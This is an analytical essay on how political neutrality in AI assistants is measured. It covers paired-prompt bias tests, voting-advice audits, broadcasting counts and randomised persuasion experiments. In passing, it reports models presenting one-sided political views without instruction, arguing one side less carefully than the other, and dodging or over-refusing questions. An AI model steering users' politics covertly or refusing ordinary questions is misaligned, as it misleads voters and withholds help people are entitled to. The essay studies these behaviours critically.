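Models can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but a Claude model grading other Claude models might give higher grades to answers that resemble its own. Anthropic therefore had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 repeat part of the grading, using 250 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the original grader, agreed with Opus 4.1 on 94% of the even-handedness verdicts and with GPT-5 on 92%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time.

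These figures are less impressive than they look. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so 92% agreement is only a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement also doesn't show that the graders are right. Models may rate the same arguments as reasonable because they were trained on similar text, and humans may disagree because they have different politics, which would be a reason to consult more of them.

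Anthropic also compared the overall scores that each grader gave the models. The even-handedness scores given by Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation above 0.99 with those given by Opus 4.1, and 0.86 with those given by GPT-5. With six models, one of which scored far below the rest, two graders can have a correlation of 0.86 and still disagree considerably about the other five.

The grades that Claude and GPT-5 gave for even-handedness differed most on Llama 4, and Anthropic examined this gap by hand in an appendix. GPT-5 had sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. For example, the model might write the essay for one side and tell the other side's supporter only that the issue is complex and people see it differently. Claude graded these pairs as failures. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both users got real help but one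 answer was clearer, deeper or better supported.

The graders were in effect disagreeing over whether abstention counts as even-handed. The swap test supports Claude here, because the model abstained on only one side. GPT-5 perhaps accepted the evasive answer because nothing in it is partisan when read alone. The disagreement would have been harder to settle if the model had given both users the same empty reply. The model would then have treated both sides equally but helped neither, and the verdict would have depended on whether the tester wanted policy neutrality of any kind or even-handed treatment in particular.

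Part of the gap may exist because Anthropic could read Claude's probabilities but not GPT-5's, so it couldn't set the two graders' thresholds at exactly the same level. Still, the choice of grader probably matters most for the models that evade most often, and Llama 4's 66% is the least certain number in the 2025 comparison.

### OpenAI's test with five slants

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) varies the person asking more than the position the model has to defend. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics taken from party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has one neutral question, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative and two emotionally charged, one from each side. On the southern border, the neutral question asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative one complains of an invasion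 and asks why the country doesn't use its military.

OpenAI wrote reference answers to show what objectivity should look like, and used them to refine the instructions for its grader, a version of GPT-5. The grader looks for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
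- covering one side more fully when the user did not ask for that;
- refusing a political question without a good reason.

It then gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107, and the GPT-5 models of October 2025 scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The grader is strict enough that even the reference answers score above zero. Bias was rare on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

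That last result has a direction, which Anthropic's percentage lacks, but it is hard to interpret. The models may be more willing to go along with liberals, or the charged liberal questions may be more provocative. The questions on a topic are not mirror images of each other, and nobody has shown that the two sets are equally heated. Anthropic's pairs are better for comparing how models treat the two sides because both requests in a pair are for the same task, though OpenAI's questions are closer to how an angry person writes.

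Under the list of biases, a model loses marks both for offering an opinion and for refusing to engage, so it can do well only by answering without taking sides. This is very close to what the Model Spec asks for, because OpenAI built the test from it. The score shows how far a model meets OpenAI's own standard, and a critic who thinks that standard is slanted will not find the slant by using the test.

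OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses, including those about recipes, code and homework, showed signs of political bias. Anthropic found that 5.75% of Claude conversations in the United States touched on politics or social issues. If ChatGPT's traffic had the same mix, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones. This is still low, but it would allow up to 100,000 biased responses in every billion responses of all kinds, and the estimate includes only biases that the grader can recognise in a single answer.

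In both companies' tests, one model writes the answers and another scores them, so the results don't measure any effect on voters. The equal profiles would earn full marks even though they gave candidate B 60 more votes than A. A pair of essays that failed the test could have no effect if readers ignored both.

### Eight approximations of neutrality

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose one idea of neutral conduct and measured how well models meet it. Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible, so they list eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single response, three to a whole system and one to all the AI systems in use. They rate each way on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's freedom to choose.

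In the table, M(x) is the system's response to request x, and y* is the answer the user would prefer. dist measures how much two answers differ in meaning, and k is a threshold. M_i is a system with bias i, and b(i) and B(i) describe the bias in a response or a system.

| Approximation | Formal definition | What the system does | Qualities it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | Declines to respond | Usefulness, freedom |
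| Avoidance | dist(M(x), {y*}) > k | Says something related but not the answer | Clarity, freedom |
| Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y_1, …, y_m} | Gives all m reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | M(x) = {y_i, b(i)} | Gives a biased answer and labels it | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | M(x\|K) ≈ M(x\|L) | Responds alike whatever it knows about the user | Freedom |
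| Reflective neutrality | For every user U_j, use M_j | Matches the user's own bias | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | M_i, B(i) | Keeps its bias and discloses it | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Var({M_1(x), …, M_n(x)}) > k | Exists alongside systems with other biases | Safety, clarity |

Uniform neutrality does best by this count and is also closest to what OpenAI tests with its five slants. Its drawback is that everyone gets a generic answer, even a user who wants help choosing a candidate who suits them. The two kinds of transparency leave the bias unchanged, and Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can sway people's political decisions even if they know about the bias.

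Some of the definitions are much weaker than the ideas behind them. Avoidance requires only that the response be far from the answer the user wanted, so a model that answered a question about school budgets by insulting the education minister would qualify. Diversity requires only that systems differ. Four assistants at 5, 10, 20 and 60 on a scale from left (0) to right (100) would qualify, even though they average about 24 and most people might use the one at 5. Fisher and colleagues say that most current models lean liberal, and conclude that a balanced ecosystem has yet to emerge.

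The researchers also tested which response-level technique GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1 use. These models are now several generations old. The researchers decided in advance that models should directly answer practical questions about voting and questions about universal human rights, refuse harmful requests, and respond to questions of political opinion with a range of views or a labelled bias. They put each of 150 political questions into 20 formats, and repeated them with a left- or right-leaning opening.

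GPT-4o came closest to these expectations. It gave several views on 99.3% of the political questions, refused every harmful request and answered 88.6% of voting questions directly. Claude was the most cautious. On human rights, it gave a range of views 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. R1 took a side without labelling it on about 21% of political questions, and Llama did so on about 8%. Llama refused only 70% of the harmful requests, and R1 refused 17%.

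GPT-4o also labelled the responses, which is awkward because it ranked first. Two people checked 15 responses from each set of questions, and the agreement rate was 75%. Claude's many-sided answers to the human rights questions counted as mistakes because the researchers had classed human rights as settled, although the same sort of answer earned GPT-4o its 99.3% on political opinion. A tester has to decide which questions are open before scoring anything, as a developer does when writing a specification.

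### Chatbots as voting advisers

A voter who asks which party to choose wants a recommendation, so a range of views or a refusal would not meet the request. In October 2025, shortly before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online voting guides that match voters' answers on policy questions to the parties' positions. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked, and one chatbot did so more than 80% of the time (*AP warns*, 2025).

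The two parties were the far-right PVV, with about 30% of the recommendations, and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, with about 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Four others, BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK, almost never came first. The University of Amsterdam (2025) adds that this was true even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

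Suppose a tester submits the views of 1,000 voters, 100 of them matched to each of ten parties. An accurate adviser would name any given pair of parties in a total of 200 cases. A chatbot that behaved like those in the audit would name the two parties it recommends most often in about 560 cases, giving hundreds of voters the wrong party.

A test that compares only left with right could miss this. If a right-wing voter took the place of a left-wing one, the advice would switch symmetrically from GroenLinks-PvdA to the PVV, but parties in the centre and smaller ones on each wing would still lose out. The BBC's image of a wheel with many spokes fits the Dutch case better than a seesaw. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests assume two opposing sides, which suits American elections, but they would need a different design for a country where a dozen parties compete.

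The authority attributed the faults to the way chatbots work (The Jakarta Post, 2025). It did not accuse the developers of favouring anyone. One plausible explanation is that a model's training data contains far more about the best-known party on each wing, so the model defaults to that party. That would be a lack of knowledge rather than a preference, but the SGP's supporters would be no better served. In its press release, as carried by Security Management, the authority also said that AI that gives voting advice should meet the European Union's requirements for high-risk systems.

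The voting guides StemWijzer and Kieskompas are not inherently neutral either. Someone chooses their statements, and a guide with five questions about farming and one about housing will recommend different parties from a guide with those numbers reversed. They are a better standard than a chatbot because they apply a fixed procedure that the parties and the public can inspect. There may be no such guide for a judicial election in an American county.

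The authority's vice-chair warned that chatbots may steer voters towards parties that don't share their views. The audit counted recommendations but did not track voters, so it can't show how many took the advice. Eight days after the warning, D66, one of the parties that the chatbots seldom recommended, narrowly came first in the election. The chatbots may still have influenced the result, since nobody knows how D66 would have done without them.

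### Minutes and speakers in broadcasting

The most systematic counts come from France, where the law requires channels to report politicians' speaking time to the broadcasting regulator. During election campaigns, the regulator tracks each candidate's speaking time, which covers only the candidate's own words, and airtime, which also includes supporters' contributions and reports about the candidate but leaves out clearly hostile coverage. This exclusion is sensible, since a channel could otherwise meet its obligation to a candidate with an hour of attacks, but it means that someone has to judge the tone of coverage before counting it.

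Airtime counts also require a judgement about who is a politician. In September 2021 the regulator decided to count the commentator Éric Zemmour, a regular on CNews who had not yet declared that he was running for president. Until then his appearances had not counted towards anyone's total, so the decision could have raised the far right's measured share of the channel's airtime without any change in what viewers heard. The economist Julia Cagé and her colleagues have tried to close this gap in their research on French television and radio by classifying guests who hold no office but have public political commitments.

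Equal minutes can also reach unequal audiences. In December 2021 the regulator formally warned CNews because it had broadcast much of the speaking time of the government and of the left-wing party La France insoumise in the middle of the night. If one party gets an hour in front of 500,000 viewers and its rival gets an hour in front of 10,000, the first party has fifty times the exposure for the same airtime. Counting viewer-minutes would correct for audience size, but it would still treat an hour of skilful evasion and an hour of successful argument as equal.

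British regulators set no quota of minutes, so researchers have done most of the counting. For a review that the BBC Trust commissioned, Mike Berry and colleagues at Cardiff University counted sources in BBC coverage of immigration, religion and the European Union in 2007 and 2012. In 2007, under a Labour government, Gordon Brown appeared 47 times and the Conservative leader, David Cameron, 26 times. In 2012, when Cameron was prime minister, he appeared 53 times and Labour's Ed Miliband 15 times.

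Prime ministers make more news than their opponents, so neither year's figures show bias on their own. Comparing the years is more informative, because a change of government is the closest broadcasting comes to swapping the two sides. The prime minister's advantage was 1.8 to 1 under Labour in 2007 and 3.5 to 1 under the Conservatives in 2012. If the news had been similar in both years, a BBC that treated the parties alike should have produced similar ratios. The news was not quite the same, though, because Europe divided the Conservatives in 2012 and Cameron, as their leader, was bound to feature in the story. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of party in the way a tester can with a model, by changing only the side and holding everything else constant.

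Two people timing the same broadcast will nearly always agree, while Anthropic's human graders agreed less consistently. Airtime counts are this reliable because they leave out most of what makes coverage fair, including how hard the questions are and whether the presenter lets people finish their answers. The 20 journalists who checked GB News against the rules were judging exactly these things, so their work was more like grading than timing.

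An assistant's equivalent of an airtime count would be the number of words it gives each side across all its real conversations. Only the developer could produce this count, and it would be hard to interpret because one side's supporters may ask for more essays than the other's.

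## Controlled experiments on effects

To find out whether an assistant changed anyone's vote, researchers can run a randomised experiment. If a lottery decides who talks to an assistant, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the assignment.

### Random assignment and the choice of control group

To test an assistant that describes candidates A and B even-handedly, researchers could recruit voters and divide them at random into three groups. The first asks the assistant about the candidates, the second reads a local newspaper's election guide and the third gets nothing. Everyone then answers factual questions about both candidates and says how they intend to vote. Score each person D = 1 for a vote for A, −1 for a vote for B and 0 for neither. The estimate is the difference between two group averages:

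mean D (assistant) − mean D (control).

This estimates Δ_A − Δ_B, with each change measured as a share of the group, so outcome neutrality requires a true value of zero. For knowledge, researchers can compare the gains in correct answers about A and about B. The two measures may disagree, because voters may learn equally much about both candidates but like what they learn about only one.

The measured effect of an assistant depends on the control group used as the baseline. Suppose candidate A has the support of 50% of the people who got nothing, 47% of those who read the newspaper and 48% of those who used the assistant. The assistant lowered A's support by two points compared with getting nothing and raised it by one point compared with reading the newspaper. Both figures are correct, and an experiment with both control groups lets readers use the baseline they can defend. A fourth group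 could talk to an assistant that refuses to discuss the election, to measure the effect of abstention.

Some control groups account for side effects of the experiment itself. The behavioural experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) compared a chatbot from the other political side with one that talked about cats and dogs, so that both groups chatted with a machine. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked their control group to record a short audio message about their own views, because people may change their minds just by thinking a question through.

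Chatbots add a complication because each participant helps create the conversation. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment identifies the effect of assigning someone to a kind of conversation, but that identifying the effect of what the two parties then say requires further assumptions. In the paper's example, a therapist and an internet troll both get an uncivil chatbot, and their conversations and opinions differ for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. This is less of a problem for studying outcome neutrality than for testing theories of persuasion, because whether an assistant tilts elections depends on the total effect of making it available, whatever people type into it.

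### How many people a claim of neutrality needs

Most experiments test whether an effect exists. A claim of outcome neutrality needs evidence that there is no effect, and failing to find one is not enough. With 500 people in each group and a vote share near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for a difference extends about six points either way. Researchers who observed no difference could not rule out a swing of five points. Smaller experiments are more likely to miss a real effect and so appear to show neutrality.

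An equivalence test avoids this mistake. The researchers first choose a margin, δ, below which they would regard a shift as negligible. They then test whether the true difference is greater than −δ and whether it is less than +δ, and claim equivalence only if they can show both at the 5% level. For a candidate's vote share p, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2p(1 − p)(z₀.₉₅ + z₀.₉₀)² / δ²,

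where z₀.₉₅ = 1.645 and z₀.₉₀ = 1.282 are points on the normal distribution. The first comes from the 5% significance level. The second gives an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero, because the 20% risk of failure divides equally between the two tests. With p = 0.5, the formula reduces to n = 4.28/δ². Ruling out a shift of one percentage point therefore takes about 43,000 people per group, and ruling out three points takes about 4,800.

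Researchers can reduce the sample size they need by asking people both before and after the experiment how they intend to vote. If 95% of people in an evenly divided control group give the same answer twice, the two answers have a correlation of 0.9, and adjusting for the first answer cuts the required sample by about 81%.

| Shift in vote share to rule out | People per group, vote measured once | People per group, adjusted for earlier vote intention |
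|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 171,000 | 32,500 |
| 1 point | 43,000 | 8,100 |
| 2 points | 10,700 | 2,000 |
| 3 points | 4,800 | 900 |
| 5 points | 1,700 | 330 |

A drawback of the adjustment is that people who have just stated a preference may stick to it to stay consistent. Frantzi and colleagues tried to limit this by asking only one question about their topic beforehand and placing it among questions on other subjects.

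A reasonable margin depends on how many voters use the assistant. A three-point shift among its users moves the overall vote by 0.15 points if 5% of voters consult it, but could decide many elections if most voters do. In a two-way race, a one-point change in vote share changes a candidate's lead by two points, so someone who cares about leads has to halve the margin, which quadruples the sample needed.

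Careless work makes neutrality easier to find in an equivalence test, because participants who ignore the chatbot, very short conversations and crude measures of opinion all pull the estimated effect towards zero. One safeguard is to include a group that talks to a model instructed to persuade. If the experiment detects that model's influence, a result near zero for the balanced model is more credible.

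### Models told to persuade

The largest experiments on AI and political opinion have studied deliberate persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points towards the side it argued for, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

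Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, and filling the conversation with facts added more. Models told to concentrate on information moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. The extra claims were often wrong. When GPT-4o concentrated on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

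These results suggest that tests of conduct should compare the number of checkable claims an answer makes for each side. If the slope of 0.3 points per claim also held for balanced answers, which nobody has shown, an answer with five more checkable claims for A than for B would favour A by 1.5 points, even if both halves were the same length and equally polite.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to a model that argued for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, with about 2,300 participants, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. The model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards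 him. In Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants, the models moved opposing voters by around 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect persisted for more than a month.

The two American models had opposite tasks but unequal effects. Trump voters may have been more responsive, or the models may have argued better for Harris. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, whose commentary Nature Asia (2025) quotes, warn that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the information models have and spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when the models are told to be truthful. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which is seldom true of someone who asks an assistant a question.

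Frantzi and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. They recruited 616 people in Britain, most of whom had a spoken conversation of about ten minutes with GPT-4o on whether feminism had gone too far. In one group the model had instructions to argue that feminism had not gone far enough, and in another that it had gone too far. The first version moved opinion by 0.96 points on an 11-point scale and the second by 0.38. When users disagreed, the first version addressed their reasons in 83% of conversations, while the second did so in 25% and changed the subject far more often. The model therefore treated the two positions unevenly despite symmetrical instructions, which explains at least part of the difference in effect. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that good arguments for the second position may also be scarcer.

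An assistant's reputation can make its effects unequal too. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), some participants read a short message implying that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to correct a mistaken belief. The message reduced the correction by 28% compared with a neutral message. Suppose an assistant normally shifts mistaken beliefs by 10 points. If only A's supporters think it is biased against them, it will shift their beliefs by about 7 points and B's supporters' beliefs by 10, even if it gives everyone the same answer. Designers can also change how much people trust an assistant. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), randomly chosen participants saw a general warning before talking to a persuasive model.

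### Models with no side to argue

A model may favour one side even without instructions to persuade. For *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues recruited 935 registered American voters while Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the presumptive nominees. Of these, 695 had five exchanges about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. All three models consistently presented views favourable to Biden, though the researchers had not asked them to favour anyone. Almost 20% of the initial Trump supporters became less supportive of him, and 24% of the initially neutral participants moved towards Biden. Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points.

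That change comes from comparing voters before and after their conversations, so it is weaker evidence than a difference from a control group would be. It is also little evidence about neutral conduct, because the models would have failed a paired-prompt test. In separate tests, they refused to describe negative effects of Biden's policies 36% of the time, compared with 17% for Trump's.

Frantzi and colleagues also included a model with no assigned position. It moved opinion by 0.37 points towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough, compared with people who only recorded their own thoughts. The model arguing the opposite case moved people almost exactly as far the other way. Sycophancy did not explain the shift. A second model classified 98% of these conversations as sycophantic, meaning that the AI affirmed the user's opinion and avoided seriously challenging it, but across the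 experiment sycophancy had no detectable association with changes of opinion. It was associated with users feeling that the AI agreed with them.

The best evidence that a model can leave people's opinions unchanged when it isn't instructed to persuade them comes from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* by Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025, revised 2026). They first measured the positions that 43 models expressed on different political topics. They then chose some of the most conservative-leaning and most liberal-leaning models on each of four topics (gun control, immigration, policing and taxes), and had 1,523 Americans discuss a policy proposal for three minutes. In some conversations the model was told to argue for its side, and in others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Other participants talked to a balanced model or to none.

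Unsteered models had no detectable effect. The odds that a participant ended up on the model's side changed by a factor of 0.98 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.17), and the average effect was −0.2 percentage points. The interval excludes the smallest effect the researchers had set in advance as meaningful, so the result shows equivalence and not just a failure to find a difference. The experiment was able to detect influence, since it found a large effect of steering, which moved people 10.6 points more than unsteered conversation did.

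The result is limited evidence of outcome neutrality. It compares conservative-leaning models with liberal-leaning ones, so if both had pushed people equally far to the left, the difference would still have been zero. Equal leftward shifts are unlikely, though, because a separate comparison with people who had talked to the balanced model or to nobody also found no effect. The intervals are still wide by electoral standards. For someone who would otherwise be equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, odds ratios of 0.82 and 1.17 correspond to shifts of about five points away from the model's side and four points towards it. Aldahoul and colleagues stopped recruiting early, under a rule they had set in advance, because they were unlikely to find an effect of unsteered models. Stopping then saves money when the aim is to detect persuasion, but researchers trying to establish neutrality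 would want to keep recruiting.

These findings need not conflict with those of Frantzi and colleagues. Their participants talked for about three times as long, and their 11-point scale could register shifts too small to turn a "support" into an "oppose". In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, participants also stayed silent in 391 of the conversations. Including these is right for measuring the effect of access to an assistant, but it dilutes any effect on the people who use it. The researchers repeated the analysis without those conversations as a check.

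### Models told to be balanced

Very few experiments have tested how a model instructed to be even-handed affects its users, and those that include one mostly use it as a baseline for other models. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Americans, split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans, talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between public services. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's share by 6.6.

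About 54% of the people who talked to a biased model recognised the bias, but the researchers found no sign that noticing it protected people. The 28% reduction from a warning about bias seems to contradict this, and it is better evidence because the warning was randomly assigned, whereas people who notice bias for themselves may differ from others in many ways.

The neutral model is more relevant to outcome neutrality because it shifted opinions despite behaving cautiously. It declined to take a position on 76% of the questions in a standard political test. In a second task, participants used it to learn about obscure topics, and most began by asking what the topic was. Two of the topics were policies that liberals usually support: laws allowing apartment buildings, and the Lacey Act of 1900, an environmental law. After talking to the neutral model, Democrats and Republicans both became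 more favourable to these policies, so much so that the liberal model had no further effect. The researchers suggest that a conservative who learns about the Lacey Act may like its criminal penalties.

This may be a case of neutral conduct with uneven effects, which is to be expected when a plain description helps one side more than the other. But the experiment had no control group without a conversation, so participants may have changed their answers partly because they had thought about the topic or been asked twice.

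On topics that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, the neutral model instead moved Republicans, on average, towards the conservative position and Democrats away from it. If these shifts were equal, the average opinion would not change, and the model would count as outcome-neutral even though it had left the parties further apart. Researchers should therefore report effects for each side's supporters as well as the overall average.

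Aldahoul and colleagues included a model instructed to present both sides, and predicted in advance that its effect would be equivalent to having no conversation. They treated this as a check on the experiment rather than its main question, and combined the two groups when estimating the effects of the other models. If responses were split evenly, each of the six conditions would have about 1,000. For groups of that size, the formula gives an 80% chance of ruling out shifts of 6.5 points or more, and a lower chance for smaller shifts. Adjusting for participants' characteristics would improve this somewhat.

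Luettgau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measured knowledge instead of votes. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, some researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount, across different models and instructions. Internet search is a good baseline because many people would use it if they had no assistant. But similar overall gains in knowledge do not show whether people learned equally about each side or whether what they learned affected their votes.

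*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) concludes that how much people learn depends more on their engagement and their confidence in dealing with politics than on the quality of the model's explanations. If one party's supporters are more engaged, an even-handed assistant may teach them more than the other party's supporters. Users' own impressions are a poor substitute for a test. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a voting-advice chatbot typically gave 5 out of 7 when asked if they understood the political landscape better, but those with a positive attitude to AI reported larger gains.

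None of these experiments had enough participants to rule out a one-point shift in vote share. That would take two groups of 43,000 people, more in total than even the 76,977 who talked to persuasive models. A company with millions of users could run a large enough experiment at modest cost by randomly varying its assistant's answers to political questions and surveying volunteers afterwards. The experiment would need consent and safeguards, because some versions of the assistant might influence a real election.

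Experiments also cover an unusual kind of conversation, in which people discuss their opinions on a set proposal. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of what users asked for in political conversations. Such requests might include help with a benefits form or a summary of a court ruling. An assistant could be neutral in a debate about taxes and still influence people through the way it summarises the news.

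### False balance in the news

Psychologists have tested one form of even treatment more directly, which is giving equal space to both sides when the evidence favours one. Researchers can check the outcome against a correct answer by asking readers how far they think experts agree.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told all participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments distinguished less clearly between issues on which the experts nearly agreed and issues on which they were divided. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, those who read the comments were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

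The comments had this effect even though readers could see the complete count. One plausible explanation is that a single quotation from each side makes the sides equally vivid, and readers remember two people disagreeing better than they remember a number. Koehler was initially thinking of climate change, but his experiments used economic questions and film critics' opinions. Political loyalty is therefore an unlikely explanation, since few people have a partisan reason to misjudge how critics rated a film.

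In three experiments on climate change articles, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that reading a view that contradicted the consensus lowered people's estimates of how much experts agreed. This happened even when the article also included someone who stated the consensus view, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Similarly, Dixon and Clarke (2013) had found that balanced stories about the supposed link between vaccines and autism left readers less certain that vaccines were safe.

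When participants in the climate experiments then read a statement emphasising the broad agreement among experts, they gave less weight to the contrarian, according to Northwestern University's account of the research. Imundo and Rapp consider such statements a promising way for journalists to include fringe views without making a settled question look controversial.

This finding and Koehler's, that people given the exact numbers still misjudged the consensus, can both be true if stating the weight of evidence partly corrects the misjudgment. The two experiments used different baselines. Koehler compared people who saw a count and two comments with people who saw only the count, and found that the count did not fully cancel the effect of the comments. Imundo and Rapp tested whether adding a statement about the weight of evidence to contrarian or balanced coverage helps. Wording and order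 may also matter, because a plain sentence at the end of an article is easier to absorb than a table of opinions at the start.

Giving each side one quotation is neutral conduct if a tester compares only the space each side gets. But it shifts readers' beliefs toward the side with fewer experts, compared with the beliefs of people who see only the number of experts on each side. The rule of due weight avoids some of this by letting editors give the minority less room or none. An assistant that quotes one scientist from each side and then mentions that 97% agree with the first would probably still leave some users thinking that the question is open. It would do better to state the consensus plainly and present the dissenting view as a minority position from the start.

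## Field studies of neutral rules with unequal results

In the months after the 2020 US presidential election, Twitter suspended far more of Donald Trump's supporters than of Joe Biden's. This difference alone does not prove bias, because outside an experiment the two sides may behave differently, so an institution can apply one rule to everyone and still penalise one side more.

### Suspensions and fact-checks on Twitter

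*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences in platform enforcement* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study of Twitter suspensions that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

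The researchers then examined which news these users had shared in the month before the election. They had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. By those ratings, the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group. Because fact-checkers might have their own biases, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople, which produced similar results.

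If Twitter suspended people for spreading unreliable news and treated every user alike, it would therefore have suspended more of the Trump group. So unequal outcomes don't prove that a policy is biased. The study can't establish that Twitter did treat users alike, and Mosleh and his colleagues say it doesn't rule out bias.

The ratio of suspensions depends on where a company sets its threshold, so the closeness of 4.4 to 4 does not show that Twitter was almost fair. Suppose users share low-quality links at random, averaging four a month in one group and one a month in the other, and the company applies the same rule to everyone. A rule that suspended anyone who shared a single link would catch 98% of the first group and 63% of the second, a ratio of 1.6. A rule that suspended people only after five links would catch 37% and 0.4%, a ratio of about 100.

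A better test of policy neutrality would compare individuals with the same record. If Trump and Biden supporters who had each shared ten low-quality links faced different chances of suspension, that would be evidence of uneven treatment, though not conclusive evidence. Twitter also suspended accounts for spam and harassment, and people who share the same links may differ in how often they do either. The test would also miss bias in the choice of rule, because a company could choose to punish the kind of misconduct that is more common on the side it dislikes and then enforce that rule evenly.

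The study is more conclusive about outcomes. Of the 4,500 users in each group, Twitter suspended about 880 Trump supporters and 200 Biden supporters. Measured by accounts lost, its moderation was not outcome-neutral compared with suspending no one. Twitter would have had to spare about 680 accounts in the Trump group to match the Biden group's rate, regardless of what their owners had done.

These users were unusually political and don't represent Americans in general. But the researchers found similar associations between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023.

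X, as Twitter is now called, has since handed much of this work to its users. They write Community Notes on posts they consider misleading, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes*, analysed 218,382 proposed notes in English from January 2023 to June 2024. Of these, 60% were on posts by Republicans. Among the notes that won enough support from both sides, 70% were on posts by Republicans, or 2.3 for every note on a post by a Democrat.

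The rise from 60% to 70% is the most informative result. It happened because 10.4% of the notes on Republican posts passed, compared with 6.8% of those on Democratic posts. If Democrats had merely been keener to write notes about their opponents, the need for agreement should have filtered out the excess notes and narrowed the gap. Renault and colleagues also compared how much each side posts, using a random sample of 474,394 posts, and found that Democrats posted more than Republicans.

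However, some of the difference could come from Republican posts having larger audiences, since a post that millions of people see is more likely to attract a note. Guessing people's party from the accounts they follow is also imprecise, and one of the two methods the researchers combined would have given a ratio of 1.7 on its own, instead of 2.3.

Even so, Community Notes, which neither side controls, produced an asymmetry in the same direction as professional fact-checkers did. Anyone who considers unequal sanctions sufficient proof of bias would have to call Community Notes biased too.

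### How often recusals cause ties

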